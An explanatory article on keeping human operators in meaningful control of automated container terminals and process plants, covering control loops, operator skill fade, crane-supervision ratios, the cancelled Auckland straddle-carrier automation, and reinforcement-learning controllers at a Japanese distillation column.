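# Keeping human operators in control of automated ports and process plants

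## What do operators of automated terminals and process plants do?

A container terminal is the part of a port where cranes and vehicles move steel cargo boxes between ships, trucks and trains. A process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, turns raw materials into products by heating, mixing, reacting or separating them, mostly as liquids and gases inside closed equipment. In both, automatic control now handles much of the moment-to-moment work, and operators supervise it, mainly from control rooms. They watch screens, set targets and finish the jobs that the automation cannot. When something goes wrong, they have to stop the equipment or run it themselves.

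Process plants made this change first. The first terminal with driverless stacking cranes opened in Rotterdam in 1993, according to Rintanen's *Automatic Stacking Crane Performance*, a set of slides for the port equipment makers' association PEMA. Adoption since then has been uneven. In *Port Infrastructure* (2024), the GAO, Congress's audit office, found some form of automation at all ten of the largest US container ports, but automated cargo-handling equipment at only four. In *Moving crane operations to the control room*, two managers at the engineering company ABB advise terminal owners to study how process plants lay out their control rooms.

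### One disturbance in a process plant

Suppose a hot afternoon warms the cooling water at a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Vapour leaves the top of the column and passes through a condenser, where cold water turns it back into liquid. Warmer water condenses less vapour, so the pressure in the column starts to rise.

A sensor sends the pressure reading to the distributed control system (DCS), the computer system that controls the plant automatically and gives operators their view of it. Within the DCS, a PID loop compares the reading with its set point, the value the pressure ought to have, and moves one valve to close the gap. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula:

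u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

Here e is the error (set point minus measured value) and u is the signal to the valve. The first term is proportional to the present error. The second adds up past error, so it keeps adjusting the signal until even a small lasting offset is gone. The third depends on how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants, Kp, Ki and Kd, for each loop. On most hot afternoons the loop opens the water valve a little further and the pressure returns to its set point without anyone needing to act.

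A basic PID loop uses one measurement to adjust one valve. Many plants therefore add advanced process control (APC), software that adjusts many loops together using a model of how the column's flows, temperatures and pressures affect each other. If the model predicts that the water valve will soon be fully open, the APC can reduce the steam that heats the column, or trim the feed, while the pressure loop can still open the valve further.

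If the pressure keeps rising, it crosses an alarm limit, and the board operator, who runs this part of the plant from the control-room screens, has to respond. The alarm shows the symptom but not the cause, which could be warm water, a failed pump, a stuck valve or a faulty sensor, and these need different remedies. The board operator can use the screens to cut the steam, or radio the field operator, who works at the equipment. The field operator can check whether the valve has moved, start a spare pump or open a bypass by hand.

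Past a further limit, the safety instrumented system closes the steam supply, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. It has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves. In *Control systems*, the UK's safety regulator, HSE, asks companies to keep such protection sufficiently independent of the control system, since the failure of a shared power supply or cable route could disable both at once. HSE also describes interlocks, which block dangerous actions by an operator or the control system.

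HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, and that exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might reduce this to one in a hundred. For ordinary controls, a company may claim no better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of running. These are old planning assumptions, which HSE wrote when parts of the main international standard were still in draft. They also assume that alarms arrive no faster than an operator can respond, so they do not cover alarm floods.

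Sometimes the operator is formally part of a plant's protection against major accidents. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, an alarm that a company relies on to prevent a major accident must include a sensor, a warning, a person's response, and the equipment that puts the response into effect. If the company claims that this arrangement cuts the risk more than tenfold, all of it, including the operator, counts as a safety instrumented system.

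### One container in an automated terminal

Two layers of software run an automated terminal. The terminal operating system keeps the inventory, plans where each container will stand and creates work orders. The equipment control software turns those orders into movements. Rintanen points out that this second layer does much of what drivers used to do, such as avoiding collisions and deciding which of two cranes in the same stack goes first. ABB notes that in yards with manned cranes, the drivers divide the work orders among themselves.

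A quay crane operator unloads containers from the ship and may work in a cabin high on the crane or at a desk, using cameras and screens. Henriksson's *Next level remote operations* counted more than 100 remotely operated quay cranes by 2018. A checker confirms which container has come off, often using cameras that read its number. A deckman on board manages the lashings and warns the operator about awkward cargo. The crane then lowers the container onto a platform or a vehicle, which at some terminals has no driver.

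An automated crane takes over at the stack. It sets the container on top of others, typically with an offset of no more than about five centimetres, and may move it at night to a better place for collection. When a truck arrives, the gate system identifies it, the terminal operating system creates an order, and the crane brings the container to the handover lane.

Suppliers disagree about whether people need to load and unload trucks. Konecranes' *Remote Operating Station (ROS)*, an undated product page, says they must, for safety reasons. Henriksson, a technology manager at the rival supplier ABB, wrote in 2018 that stacking cranes could already land containers on trucks automatically, leaving people to handle only exceptions. Both companies were describing their own products. Rintanen's account suggests that practice varies, with remote operators typically handling street trucks and some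 terminals having fully automated the job. Where a person does it, the work may only involve guiding the container through what GAO calls the final inches.

Everything else that reaches the remote operator is exception handling, which means working on moves that the automation cannot finish. For example, a container may be damaged, or the wind may have shifted it. A few of the port officials and companies that GAO interviewed said that rain or fog can obscure cameras and sensors when a driver in the cab might still see. This is also a problem for the remote operator, who depends on the same cameras. ABB said in 2014 that people no longer control the process continuously but "monitor, handle exceptions, and manage automated resources".

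### How a learned controller differs

Engineers choose the form of a PID loop and tune its constants. For an advanced process control (APC) system, they build the model and specify the operating limits. For a learned controller, they choose a goal and a training method, and the training produces the control rule. The ENEOS distillation column in Japan has run under a learned controller since 2022.

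The usual method in process-control research is reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, typically in a simulation, receives a score for the results, and adjusts its rule for choosing them until the score stops improving. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting rule as a policy, which maps the state of the process to a control action. The policy is often a neural network, whose individual parameters do not correspond to anything an engineer would recognise in the plant.

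How a learned controller behaves depends heavily on the score used to train it. Gu and colleagues worked with a simulated industrial process in which a controller had to raise an output from 50 to 70 while limiting energy use and wear. The simulation's standard score counted only energy and wear, which rewarded doing nothing. A score based only on the error rewarded violent swings of the controls. The researchers combined error, energy and wear into one score, then trained each of three learning algorithms 50 times from scratch. With two of the algorithms, a run either solved the task or got stuck in a bad solution, and one stuck controller drove the output to 100.

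Liveline Technologies, the researchers' employer, funded the work, and a simulation differs greatly from a real refinery. Still, the result is a good reason to test the specific controller a plant will install, not just the method that produced it. The researchers' remedy was to fix two settings at the values the best learned controller had found and let a PID loop handle the rest. This hybrid scored −203.46, where zero would be perfect, against −204.92 for the best learned controller and −291.56 for a PID loop without those settings.

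Those runs failed in the same simulation used to train them. A controller can also train well and then fail when conditions change. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies but learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A plant controller could learn a similar shortcut, such as a link between two temperatures that held throughout training but breaks when a heat exchanger fouls.

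PID loops and APC also perform badly far from the conditions they were designed for. But an engineer can read their rules and work out roughly where they stop applying, which is much harder with a neural network. Bloor and colleagues add that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself address closed-loop stability, the assurance that a controller will settle the process rather than make it oscillate.

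A learned controller can also be hard for an operator to anticipate, even if it always responds to the same readings in the same way. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains that the controller's current action gives no information about its later decisions. An operator who sees the steam drop by two per cent cannot tell whether this is a brief correction or the start of a large cut. By contrast, many APC systems calculate a series of future moves, which a screen can display. The 2025 paper proposes letting the learning adjust only the settings of a procedure written by experts, within a range that they have certified.

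### Meaningful control

It is hard to say when a person operating an automated system controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, addressed this question in the debate over autonomous weapons. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters, may lack the information to do more than press a button when a light goes on, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

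Their own account sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. The snow detector fails this condition. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects. That person could be a designer far away. Because the account is about moral responsibility, it does not establish whether the operator on shift can do anything useful.

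Meaningful control has four parts: the operator knows what the system is doing, has the time and authority to decide, has a working means to act, and has the skill to use it. The first part is missing when a column's pressure is at its set point and the operator does not realise that the water valve is almost fully open. Time is missing when a remote operator sees a truck driver step under a descending container two seconds before it lands. Another operator might have ten minutes but no authority, because shutting down the unit needs a manager's consent. The operator has no working means to act when the stop command travels over the network that has just failed. An operator with all of these may still lack skill, and make the pressure swing after taking the column into manual control.

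This definition does not match the more familiar distinction between human-in-the-loop and closed-loop control. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the machine recommends and a person must approve or carry out each action, but an operator who approves every recommendation by reflex has little meaningful control. Under closed-loop control, the controller moves the equipment itself. An operator still has a good deal of meaningful control if they can follow what the controller is doing and have the time, means and skill to take over from it.

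### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic explanation of why an operator might lack the necessary skill. Bainbridge, who was writing mainly about process plants, argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the operator's work as they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary mix of hard tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little thought given to the person who must do them.

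Operators used to build the skill for hard tasks by doing the easy ones. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a novice. Operators are called to take over when something is already wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge argues that knowledge also depends on practice, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She warned that the early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits would have no chance to acquire.

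Even a skilled operator needs to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. The automation may also have hidden a fault by compensating for it. In the column, for example, the loop holds the pressure steady by opening the water valve, so the trend becomes visible only once the valve is fully open.

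Bainbridge also did not think that people could simply watch more carefully. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms can do the watching, but somebody has to notice when they fail. And if a computer is used because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, even though the computers she was writing about followed rules that people had written down.

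Bainbridge reasons mostly from a handful of studies, several of them from aviation. She does not estimate how fast skills fade or how often takeovers fail, and she does not argue against automation. She cites one experiment in which manual control gave better results on a single loop, but an autopilot helped in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and considers a reliable automatic response essential for failures that unfold within seconds. For other cases, she suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator, though she cautions that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of. Training may need the most spending where automation is most successful, because operators there so rarely have to step in.

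Her reasoning applies fairly directly to terminals, although she did not discuss them. ABB reported in 2014 that, in its simulations, a very inexperienced crane operator using automation was more productive than an experienced one working manually. This is a supplier's claim, but if it is right, a terminal has little commercial reason to give its operators routine manual practice, even though they would still need manual skill to land containers that the automation could not.

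### Oversight, fallback and skill

A site's owner or a regulator can test whether the people there have meaningful control. Oversight is the ability to notice that the system is going wrong, understand why, and step in while that still helps. Evidence of it comes from what operators saw and did in real upsets and control-room experiments, and from how much equipment each operator has to watch.

When normal control fails or the operator stops trusting it, the site must fall back to another way of running, standing by or stopping. This is much harder at some sites than others. HSE distinguishes protective actions that only isolate equipment or cut its power from those that need continued effort, such as emergency cooling. The second kind depends on power and other supplies that may also have failed. A safe stop can still leave the work undone. For example, a terminal that can halt its cranes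 safely may be unable to move containers manually.

Skill is the hardest of the three to judge from outside, because on an ordinary shift an operator who has not taken manual control for a year looks the same as one who did so last week. Testing it requires operators to run the process or the crane manually, on the equipment or a simulator, and to do it again after months without practice.

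## How much can one remote operator control in a container terminal?

The number of cranes one remote operator can control depends mainly on the type of crane. ABB's product page for remote operation says that one person can supervise around 25 automated stacking cranes. A quay crane usually still needs its own operator because many of its tasks require a person, whereas stacking cranes need one mainly to handle exceptions.

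### At the desk in Rotterdam and Long Beach

The quay cranes at APM Terminals' Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam have no cabins. Ben den Otter, who used to work in a crane cabin, now moves containers there from a control room. He described the change in a promotional video by ABB. According to Port Technology International's *Watch Part Two of ABB's #RemoteCraneOperators Series*, he found it very difficult at first to leave the crane alone. "You want to interfere, you want to take over, but you can't do that," he said.

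Den Otter did not explain why he couldn't take over. He may have lacked the authority, because the terminal's rules forbade it, or the means, because the controls ignored his joystick during an automatic movement. Or he may have had both and learned that stepping in only slowed the lift, in which case he could still have acted when it mattered. A terminal can find out which of these applies by having an operator try to interrupt an automatic movement.

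In the same series, Eric Gonzales of Long Beach Container Terminal in California described helping with lifts for ships, trains and trucks. He and his colleagues were working three desks and "babysitting 32 cranes", according to Port Technology International's *Watch ABB's Final #RemoteCraneOperators Video*. That is about 11 stacking cranes per desk, less than half of ABB's figure. Both numbers come from a supplier's marketing, and neither is a measured limit.

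Operators at a stacking-yard desk handle exceptions and, at some terminals, truck lifts. When a crane gets stuck, the operator has to work out what went wrong from camera pictures and software screens. In *Human-Machine Interfaces*, Saanen and Shirzad of TBA, a port technology company in Delft, argue that terminal control systems support exception handling poorly and scatter the necessary information over several programs. As a result, they say, the person in charge of a driverless fleet needs "mastermind skills". An operator could therefore see the crane clearly on camera and still not know why it stopped.

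### Why the ratio depends on exceptions

ABB says that its figure of 25 falls if a terminal keeps parts of the process manual. Truck lanes are one example. ABB reports that a recent update at one of the port company HHLA's terminals in Hamburg introduced the first steps towards unloading trucks automatically. Each truck lift that no longer needs a person gives the remote operator more time for other cranes. However, staffing doesn't depend only on workload, because some US labour contracts set a minimum number of staff.

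The number of cranes one operator can handle depends heavily on how often the cranes need help. Suppose one operator looks after 25 cranes, each making 15 moves an hour, and 5% of the moves need help that takes 90 seconds on average. About 19 of the 375 moves each hour then need help, which takes 28 minutes, or 47% of the operator's time. If 10% of the moves need help, the operator is busy 94% of the time.

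The wait grows much faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue with one server, jobs arrive at random, the time each one takes also varies at random, and the operator handles them in order. The mean wait before help begins is then:

W = S · ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here S is the average time a job takes (1.5 minutes) and ρ is the fraction of time the operator is busy. At 5%, the mean wait is about 1.3 minutes. At 10%, it is 22.5 minutes, because the operator has almost no spare time to clear a backlog.

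The second figure is too pessimistic. It implies that about 14 of the 25 cranes are waiting at any moment, yet the model assumes that all 25 keep working and producing new exceptions. A version in which a stopped crane makes no moves gives shorter waits:

| Moves needing help | Operator busy (simple queue) | Mean wait (simple queue) | Operator busy (stopped cranes make no moves) | Mean wait (stopped cranes make no moves) |
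|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 1.3 min | 45% | 1.1 min |
| 10% | 94% | 22.5 min | 82% | 4.1 min |

Even in this version, the wait nearly quadruples when the share of exceptions doubles. At 10%, about three of the 25 cranes stand still on average, so the yard loses roughly an eighth of its capacity.

Staffing like that at Long Beach leaves operators much more spare time. Under the same assumptions, if 10% of moves needed help, three operators who could each help any of 32 cranes would be busy 40% of the time, and the mean wait would be about seven seconds. They would have no spare time only if a quarter of all moves needed help. The real terminal's moves per hour, share of exceptions and time per exception could all be quite different, so these figures are not estimates for it.

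Both versions of the model also assume that exceptions arrive independently. In a real yard, fog can obscure the view of many cameras at once, and a fault in shared software can stop every crane, as a cyberattack did in Rotterdam in 2017. If all 25 cranes in the example needed 90 seconds of help at the same moment, the last would wait 36 minutes. The 90-second average also obscures the occasional job that takes half an hour, and the model doesn't account for fatigue, mistakes, or urgent jobs that should be handled first.

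A more serious omission is oversight, because only a crane that has already stopped joins the queue. If a crane keeps working but does the wrong thing, the operator has to notice, and has little time to do so. An operator who spent every free minute watching could give each crane about 76 seconds an hour in the 5% case and nine seconds in the 10% case. A ratio of 25 to one may therefore be workable for keeping containers moving, but it relies on the automation to detect its own dangerous faults.

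### What operators lose and gain by leaving the cabin

Researchers have studied remote crane work mostly by talking to operators. *Enhancing the user experience of the crane operator* (2012), a Finnish study connected with the research centre VTT and the crane maker Konecranes, compared cabin work with remote work through 12 operator interviews and observations. The study found that remote work brought more sources of uncertainty and that cabin work was more dynamic. The researchers concluded that a remote desk should aim to restore a sense of control and a feeling of presence at the crane. They recommended controls with a realistic feel and a single coherent view of the operation.

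*The Impacts of Different Work Locations and Levels of Automation* (2022) reports interviews with eight operators at a terminal in Indonesia, all of whom had worked with both manual cranes and semi-automated remote ones. This helps separate the effects of the job from differences between the operators. Both the move to a desk and the automation affected their experience, for better and for worse.

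These are small studies of how the work feels. They can help a designer find what is missing from an operator's desk, but they can't show how often remote operators misjudge a lift or how many cranes one person can safely watch.

An ordinary camera picture is flat, so a remote operator loses the depth perception that comes from having two eyes and must judge the gap below a container from other cues, such as shadows or a second camera angle. A wide field of view does not restore depth. ABB may well be right that its cameras give a better field of view than the human eye, but that does not show that operators can judge distance as well from a desk as from the cabin. A proper test would have the same operators land containers from both places and compare their times and errors.

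Operators also lose information that cameras don't capture. Grant Williams, a stevedore in Auckland, said that a driver can gauge gusts of wind and tell from the equipment that something is about to happen. "Many a time I've heard a sound and stopped," he said in an interview for Haworth and Smith's *Lessons in Failure* (2023), a report commissioned by the International Transport Workers' Federation, a global body of unions. A terminal could send sound to the desk, but someone looking after 25 cranes could hardly listen to them all.

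### Safety and performance across terminals

The 2024 GAO report has a much broader scope but uses similar evidence. GAO interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators and other industry bodies. It also searched for studies published since 2018 but found too few to support broad conclusions, and it found no usable data on the effects of automation.

Between 12 and 22 of the people interviewed said that automation can make ports safer because it keeps people away from heavy machinery. One terminal operator said its site used to have two or three injuries a month, and that some past injuries had been fatal. The operator reported no injuries in the months since it adopted automated gantry cranes. This is one company's account of an unstated number of months, but the explanation is plausible. It supports fencing workers out of the yard more than it supports remote supervision, because a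 worker outside the yard is safe from the cranes whether or not anyone is watching the screens.

Opinions on performance were more divided. Most interviewees said that automation can increase capacity, for example by stacking containers closer together. But two terminal operators, one American and one foreign, said that after several years their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment, which they had not expected. A few interviewees found remotely operated cranes more productive, and a few found them less productive. One terminal tried remote operation in its yard but went back to cabins because the work was slower and the crane operators liked it less.

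A 2018 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which Haworth and Smith quote, supports this. The industry expected automation to raise productivity by 10 to 35%, but productivity at automated ports had fallen by 7 to 15%. Terminals may have improved since then. Newer figures come from Auckland, where the port automated part of its terminal and then went back to drivers.

### Auckland's automated straddle carriers

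Ports of Auckland decided in 2016 to automate part of its container terminal. It had little room to expand and hoped to stack containers higher. According to Konecranes' *Automated Straddle Carriers*, the port planned to buy 27 automated straddle carriers, tall wheeled machines that drive over a container, lift it and carry it between their legs. These would stack containers and load and unload trucks, while drivers would keep using the older machines to carry containers elsewhere in the terminal.

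Ports of Auckland had to stay open while it automated, so it split the terminal into an automated northern section and a manual southern one. In AJOT's *Ports of Auckland outlines the timetable for completing automation*, the port compares this to heart surgery during a game of tennis. The automated yard began serving ships in September 2020.

One weekend that November, an automated straddle carrier weighing about 70 tonnes failed to make a left turn, went straight over a low retaining wall and hit a container. Matt Ball, the port's spokesman, told RNZ that the control system had become overloaded, and that after the impact "the systems kicked in and stopped it" (*Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback*). He did not mention a remote operator. The port halted all 27 machines, notified the safety regulator WorkSafe and updated the software.

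Ball said that nobody had been in danger, because an electronic boundary, or geofence, would have stopped the machine before it left the automated area. The geofence ran on a different system from the one that drove the machines, and the port had tested it more thoroughly. This resembles the separation between ordinary controls and safety systems that HSE asks for in process plants. However, a geofence only keeps machines inside the boundary and does not prevent collisions there.

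A remote operator probably could not have prevented this incident. The machines travelled at 22 km/h, or about six metres a second, according to Cubic's *Furious Phil Goff on a future without port automation*, a repost of an interview by the news site Newsroom. If an operator had been watching the right screen and had taken three seconds to see the missed turn and press stop, the machine would have travelled 18 metres before it began to brake.

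Four months later, an independent review found a wider gap. Auckland Council had commissioned it from CHASNZ, a construction safety charity, after a second worker died at the port. The *Ports of Auckland Independent Health and Safety Review* praises the project's innovative approach and says that safety was clearly a priority. But it concludes that the project could not make a robust safety case, meaning a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the whole system was safe enough to run. Earlier outside reviews by the accountancy firm KPMG had been limited in scope and not technical, and a specialist's analysis of accident causes and controls was unfinished.

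The reviewers also wanted human factors specialists to look at control rooms across the port. They did not work to the standards of a legal investigation, and they could not verify some of their sources. Still, their finding is compatible with Ball's assurance, because a port can test its geofence rigorously without having shown that the rest of the system is safe.

The port accepted that it needed a safety assurance review before it automated the whole terminal. It set three other conditions: agreed levels of productivity and software stability, and enough trained staff.

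At about three in the morning on 17 June 2021, a software fault caused another collision, in which a container carried by an automated straddle carrier struck one in a stack. Port Technology International's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations* reports the port's explanation but not how anyone detected the collision or what stopped the machine. The port again said that the geofence had kept people safe, but this time added that a repeat could put someone at risk. It suspended automated operations, expanded the manual yard and kept a smaller automated area for testing.

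The Maritime Union of New Zealand represents workers at the port. In its *Automation project at Ports of Auckland requires intervention* (2021), national secretary Craig Harrison says that management was right to take the system offline and that the port should now consider scaling back or abandoning the project. After both collisions, it was managers who protected people from a repeat, by taking the whole fleet out of service.

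Testing resumed, and the port aimed to finish by March 2022. It missed that date, and in June 2022 a largely new board cancelled the project. According to interest.co.nz, the board said the system was not performing as expected and that it had no confidence in the timeline or final cost. Two independent assessments had advised that the system needed a lot more time and money, but neither could say how much.

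Ports of Auckland wrote off about NZ$65 million, mainly for automation software and the guidance system, but kept the new wharf and cranes. Roger Gray, the chief executive, did not rule out automation for good. "What we've said no to is this project," he said in RNZ's *Ports of Auckland scraps $65m automation project* (2022).

The board then asked Mark Binns, an infrastructure expert, to review how this had happened. His short report, published that September, is mostly about governance. The Maritime Executive's *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022) quotes him as saying that the business case relied on untested assumptions and that its worst shortcoming was its lack of analysis of the IT risks. The board had not made sure that it understood the risks or that the project team had enough experts in the port's work. RNZ's *Ports of Auckland automation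 project review finds poor management* (2022) adds that personality clashes had contributed to a poor working culture.

Haworth and Smith quote Binns as saying that the project had changed vital test criteria in a way that made the acceptance tests easier to pass, and that he could not identify the reason. If he was right, the port had weakened its main chance to find faults, including software faults, before the machines went into service.

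### The union's account and the port's

The union side says that managers ignored warnings. Workers told Haworth and Smith that the automated machines made movements nobody had programmed, and that drivers of manual straddle carriers were afraid to work near them. Williams, who had worked on the automated machines, said that he and others had reported small faults, but that the project went ahead to meet its timetable. The report also argues that managers pushed drivers in the manual yard to work faster because the automated side was falling behind, and that injuries rose.

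Haworth and Smith say openly that they wanted to draw lessons from a failure, and Smith's firm regularly works for unions. Some of their claims need care, including the link they draw between automation and the deaths of three port workers between 2018 and 2022. They say in the report that automated machinery did not directly cause any of the deaths. They connect the deaths to automation through management's priorities, a causal argument that the accident records alone could not establish.

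Their comparison of the two yards is weaker than it looks. They report that the automated yard, about a third of the terminal, handled around 50,000 of roughly 650,000 containers in nine months. The larger number seems to be in twenty-foot units, which count a long container as two, so the automated share could have been as high as 15% instead of 8%. They also say testing never used more than six of the 27 machines at once, so the small total is weak evidence of how fast each machine worked. Tony Gibson, the chief executive at the time, said the automated machines matched the manual ones on turnaround, although he conceded there were software and productivity glitches.

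The port's former leaders continued to defend the project. Gibson and the former chair, Liz Coutts, said it could have succeeded and blamed its failure on the pandemic and workers' attitudes. The new management did not go that far, but called the attempt bold and said it had been made for the right reasons. Haworth and Smith reply that other New Zealand ports also had unions and faced the pandemic, without the same collapse in performance.

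The two sides also disagree, in effect, about what operators should do. The Newsroom interview lists "skittish operators intervening" among the project's problems. To a manager, each unnecessary stop wastes time and makes the software look worse than it is, but someone who has just seen a straddle carrier miss a turn and cross a wall would say that stopping a machine that behaves oddly is the operator's job. Comparing a log of each intervention with the machine's own record of what it was doing could settle the disagreement. Nobody can tell from the number of interventions alone whether the operators were nervous or right.

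### Back to drivers

Cancelling the project left the port with 27 machines designed to run without anyone on board. Gray told the NZ Herald in 2023 that converting them for drivers would cost about NZ$16 million. Konecranes, the supplier in the failed project, would do the work. The company began with one machine in Europe to test the design, and the port expected the whole fleet to take another 18 months.

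The port had also laid off staff in anticipation of automation, and was short of workers when shipping surged during the pandemic. By 2023 it had hired another 60 to 70 people so it could return to manual work. It finished converting the straddle carriers in its 2025 financial year, according to DCN's *Port of Auckland beats expectations*, about three years after it cancelled the automation project.

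Performance has improved since. The port handled 883,516 twenty-foot units that year, up from 811,565 in the year of the cancellation, and near misses with the potential for serious harm fell by 20%. The drivers can't take all the credit, because the port also had new managers, more staff, a new labour agreement and no pandemic. Volume was still below the 973,722 units of 2018, when the automated machines were only starting to arrive.

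### Newer machines

Other ports in Australia and New Zealand still adopted or planned driverless vehicles after Auckland's failure. *VICT straddles new technology* (Crisp, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Victoria International Container Terminal in Melbourne had put four new automatic straddle carriers into service. That terminal is fully automated, whereas Auckland's automated carriers had to share the terminal with a manual yard. In New Zealand, Napier Port planned to introduce 12 driverless electric trucks in 2026, at a cost of NZ$20 million to NZ$25 million including related works, according to Hawke's Bay Today.

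Neither project clearly shows that machine learning controls the vehicles, because a vehicle can drive itself by rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning is better established in planning. GAO found that by June 2023, five of the ten largest US container ports and all ten foreign ports it examined had at least one terminal using artificial intelligence or machine learning. Terminals can build such tools into the terminal operating system to schedule work and assign equipment.

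There is very little public evidence about what people supervise when learned dispatching systems are running, or how often they overrule them. The task would differ from a crane operator's because the supervisor has to judge a plan, often before its effects are visible. The plan may bury an urgent container under three others even though each lift goes perfectly, and the crane cameras would not show the problem.

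## How do learned controllers run a working plant?

The fullest public account of a learned controller in a process plant is about a distillation column at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. JSR owned the plant when the project began in 2020, and ENEOS Materials took it over in April 2022. Nearly all the evidence comes from those companies and from Yokogawa, which built the controller and sells others like it.

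### Two valves, every 15 minutes

The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady because swings can spoil the product. Waste heat and steam both heat the column, but the steam costs money. The operators had to use as much waste heat as possible without disturbing the liquid level or the product's quality.

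They did this by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura described the work in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa.

Plant staff recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they tried to automate the valves with the DCS and with APC, but could not. According to a Yokogawa press release (2022), PID loops generally work poorly when several disturbances arrive together or the target keeps changing, and APC works poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in the feed, and changes to the equipment. At Yokkaichi, rain or snow could suddenly cool the column, and operators had to consider how each valve would affect the level.

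A different APC system might have done the job, even though the plant's own attempts failed. A better test would have compared the learned controller with a new APC design for the same two valves. But ENEOS chose a task that its existing automation had left to people. Sakura says the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well.

### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), in 2018. Like other reinforcement learning methods, it needs a state (what the controller can measure), a set of actions, and a reward that scores the result.

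An experiment with three water tanks shows what these look like in practice. In Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, researchers from Yokogawa and the Nara Institute used an earlier version of the algorithm, without the "factorial" part. Water ran from the top tank through the middle one to the bottom one, and the controller had to hold the bottom tank at 30% full by moving a single valve. The state consisted of six readings: three levels, two flows and the valve's position. Every two seconds, the controller could move the valve by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. Its reward was:

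R = 0.1 · (30 − |L − 30|)

L is the level of the bottom tank in per cent. The reward is 3 when the level is exactly right and 0 when the tank is empty.

The part of the algorithm that learns from these rewards comes from Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*. For every state s and action a, it keeps a number called the action preference, Ψ. After each round of training, k, it updates the preferences:

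Ψₖ₊₁(s, a) = Ψₖ(s, a) + r(s, a) + γ · E[MΨₖ(s′)] − MΨₖ(s)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. E is the average over possible next states. MΨ(s) is the average preference in state s, weighted by how likely the controller is to choose each action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The last three terms roughly measure how much better the action is than the controller's usual choice in that state, and the action's preference rises if it is better.

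The preferences determine the policy, π, which gives the probability of choosing each action:

πₖ(a | s) = exp(η · Ψₖ(s, a)) / Σ exp(η · Ψₖ(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and η is a positive constant. Azar and colleagues derived both formulas by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the new policy departs from the old one. The penalty is 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, so a small η keeps each change in the policy small.

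Suppose there are two actions, both with a starting preference of 0, η is 1, and future rewards don't count. If the first action earns one point more than the second in each of the first three rounds, the probability of choosing it rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and then 95%. If a faulty measurement in the fourth round makes the second action look one point better, the probability falls only to 88%. A method that always switched to whichever action looked best in the latest round would choose the wrong one.

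This is why the method tolerates noisy data. Azar and colleagues proved that how far it can fall short of the best policy depends on the average of the errors over all rounds, so random errors tend to cancel, whereas for the standard methods they compared it with, the shortfall depends on the largest errors. But the guarantee is loose because it multiplies the error by 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 760 when γ is 0.95. It is therefore little help in predicting how well a particular controller will run a particular column.

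### Why it needs few trials

Real equipment has far too many possible states to list a preference for each. Cui's (2017) doctoral thesis at the Nara Institute, *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, dealt with this by adding a kernel, a formula that measures how similar two situations are. The program stores selected examples from its trials and estimates the preferences in a new situation from the most similar ones. It adds an example only if the stored ones cannot represent it well. For a simulated robot arm with five joints, the kernel version needed fewer than 200 stored examples, while a conventional grid would have needed about 1.24 million functions to represent the preferences.

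With the type of kernel that Cui used, similarity falls almost to zero when the plant is far from every stored example. The estimated preferences for all actions then become nearly equal, and the controller has no good basis for choosing among them. An engineer could in principle monitor how far the plant is from the stored examples and warn the operator, which would be harder with an ordinary neural network.

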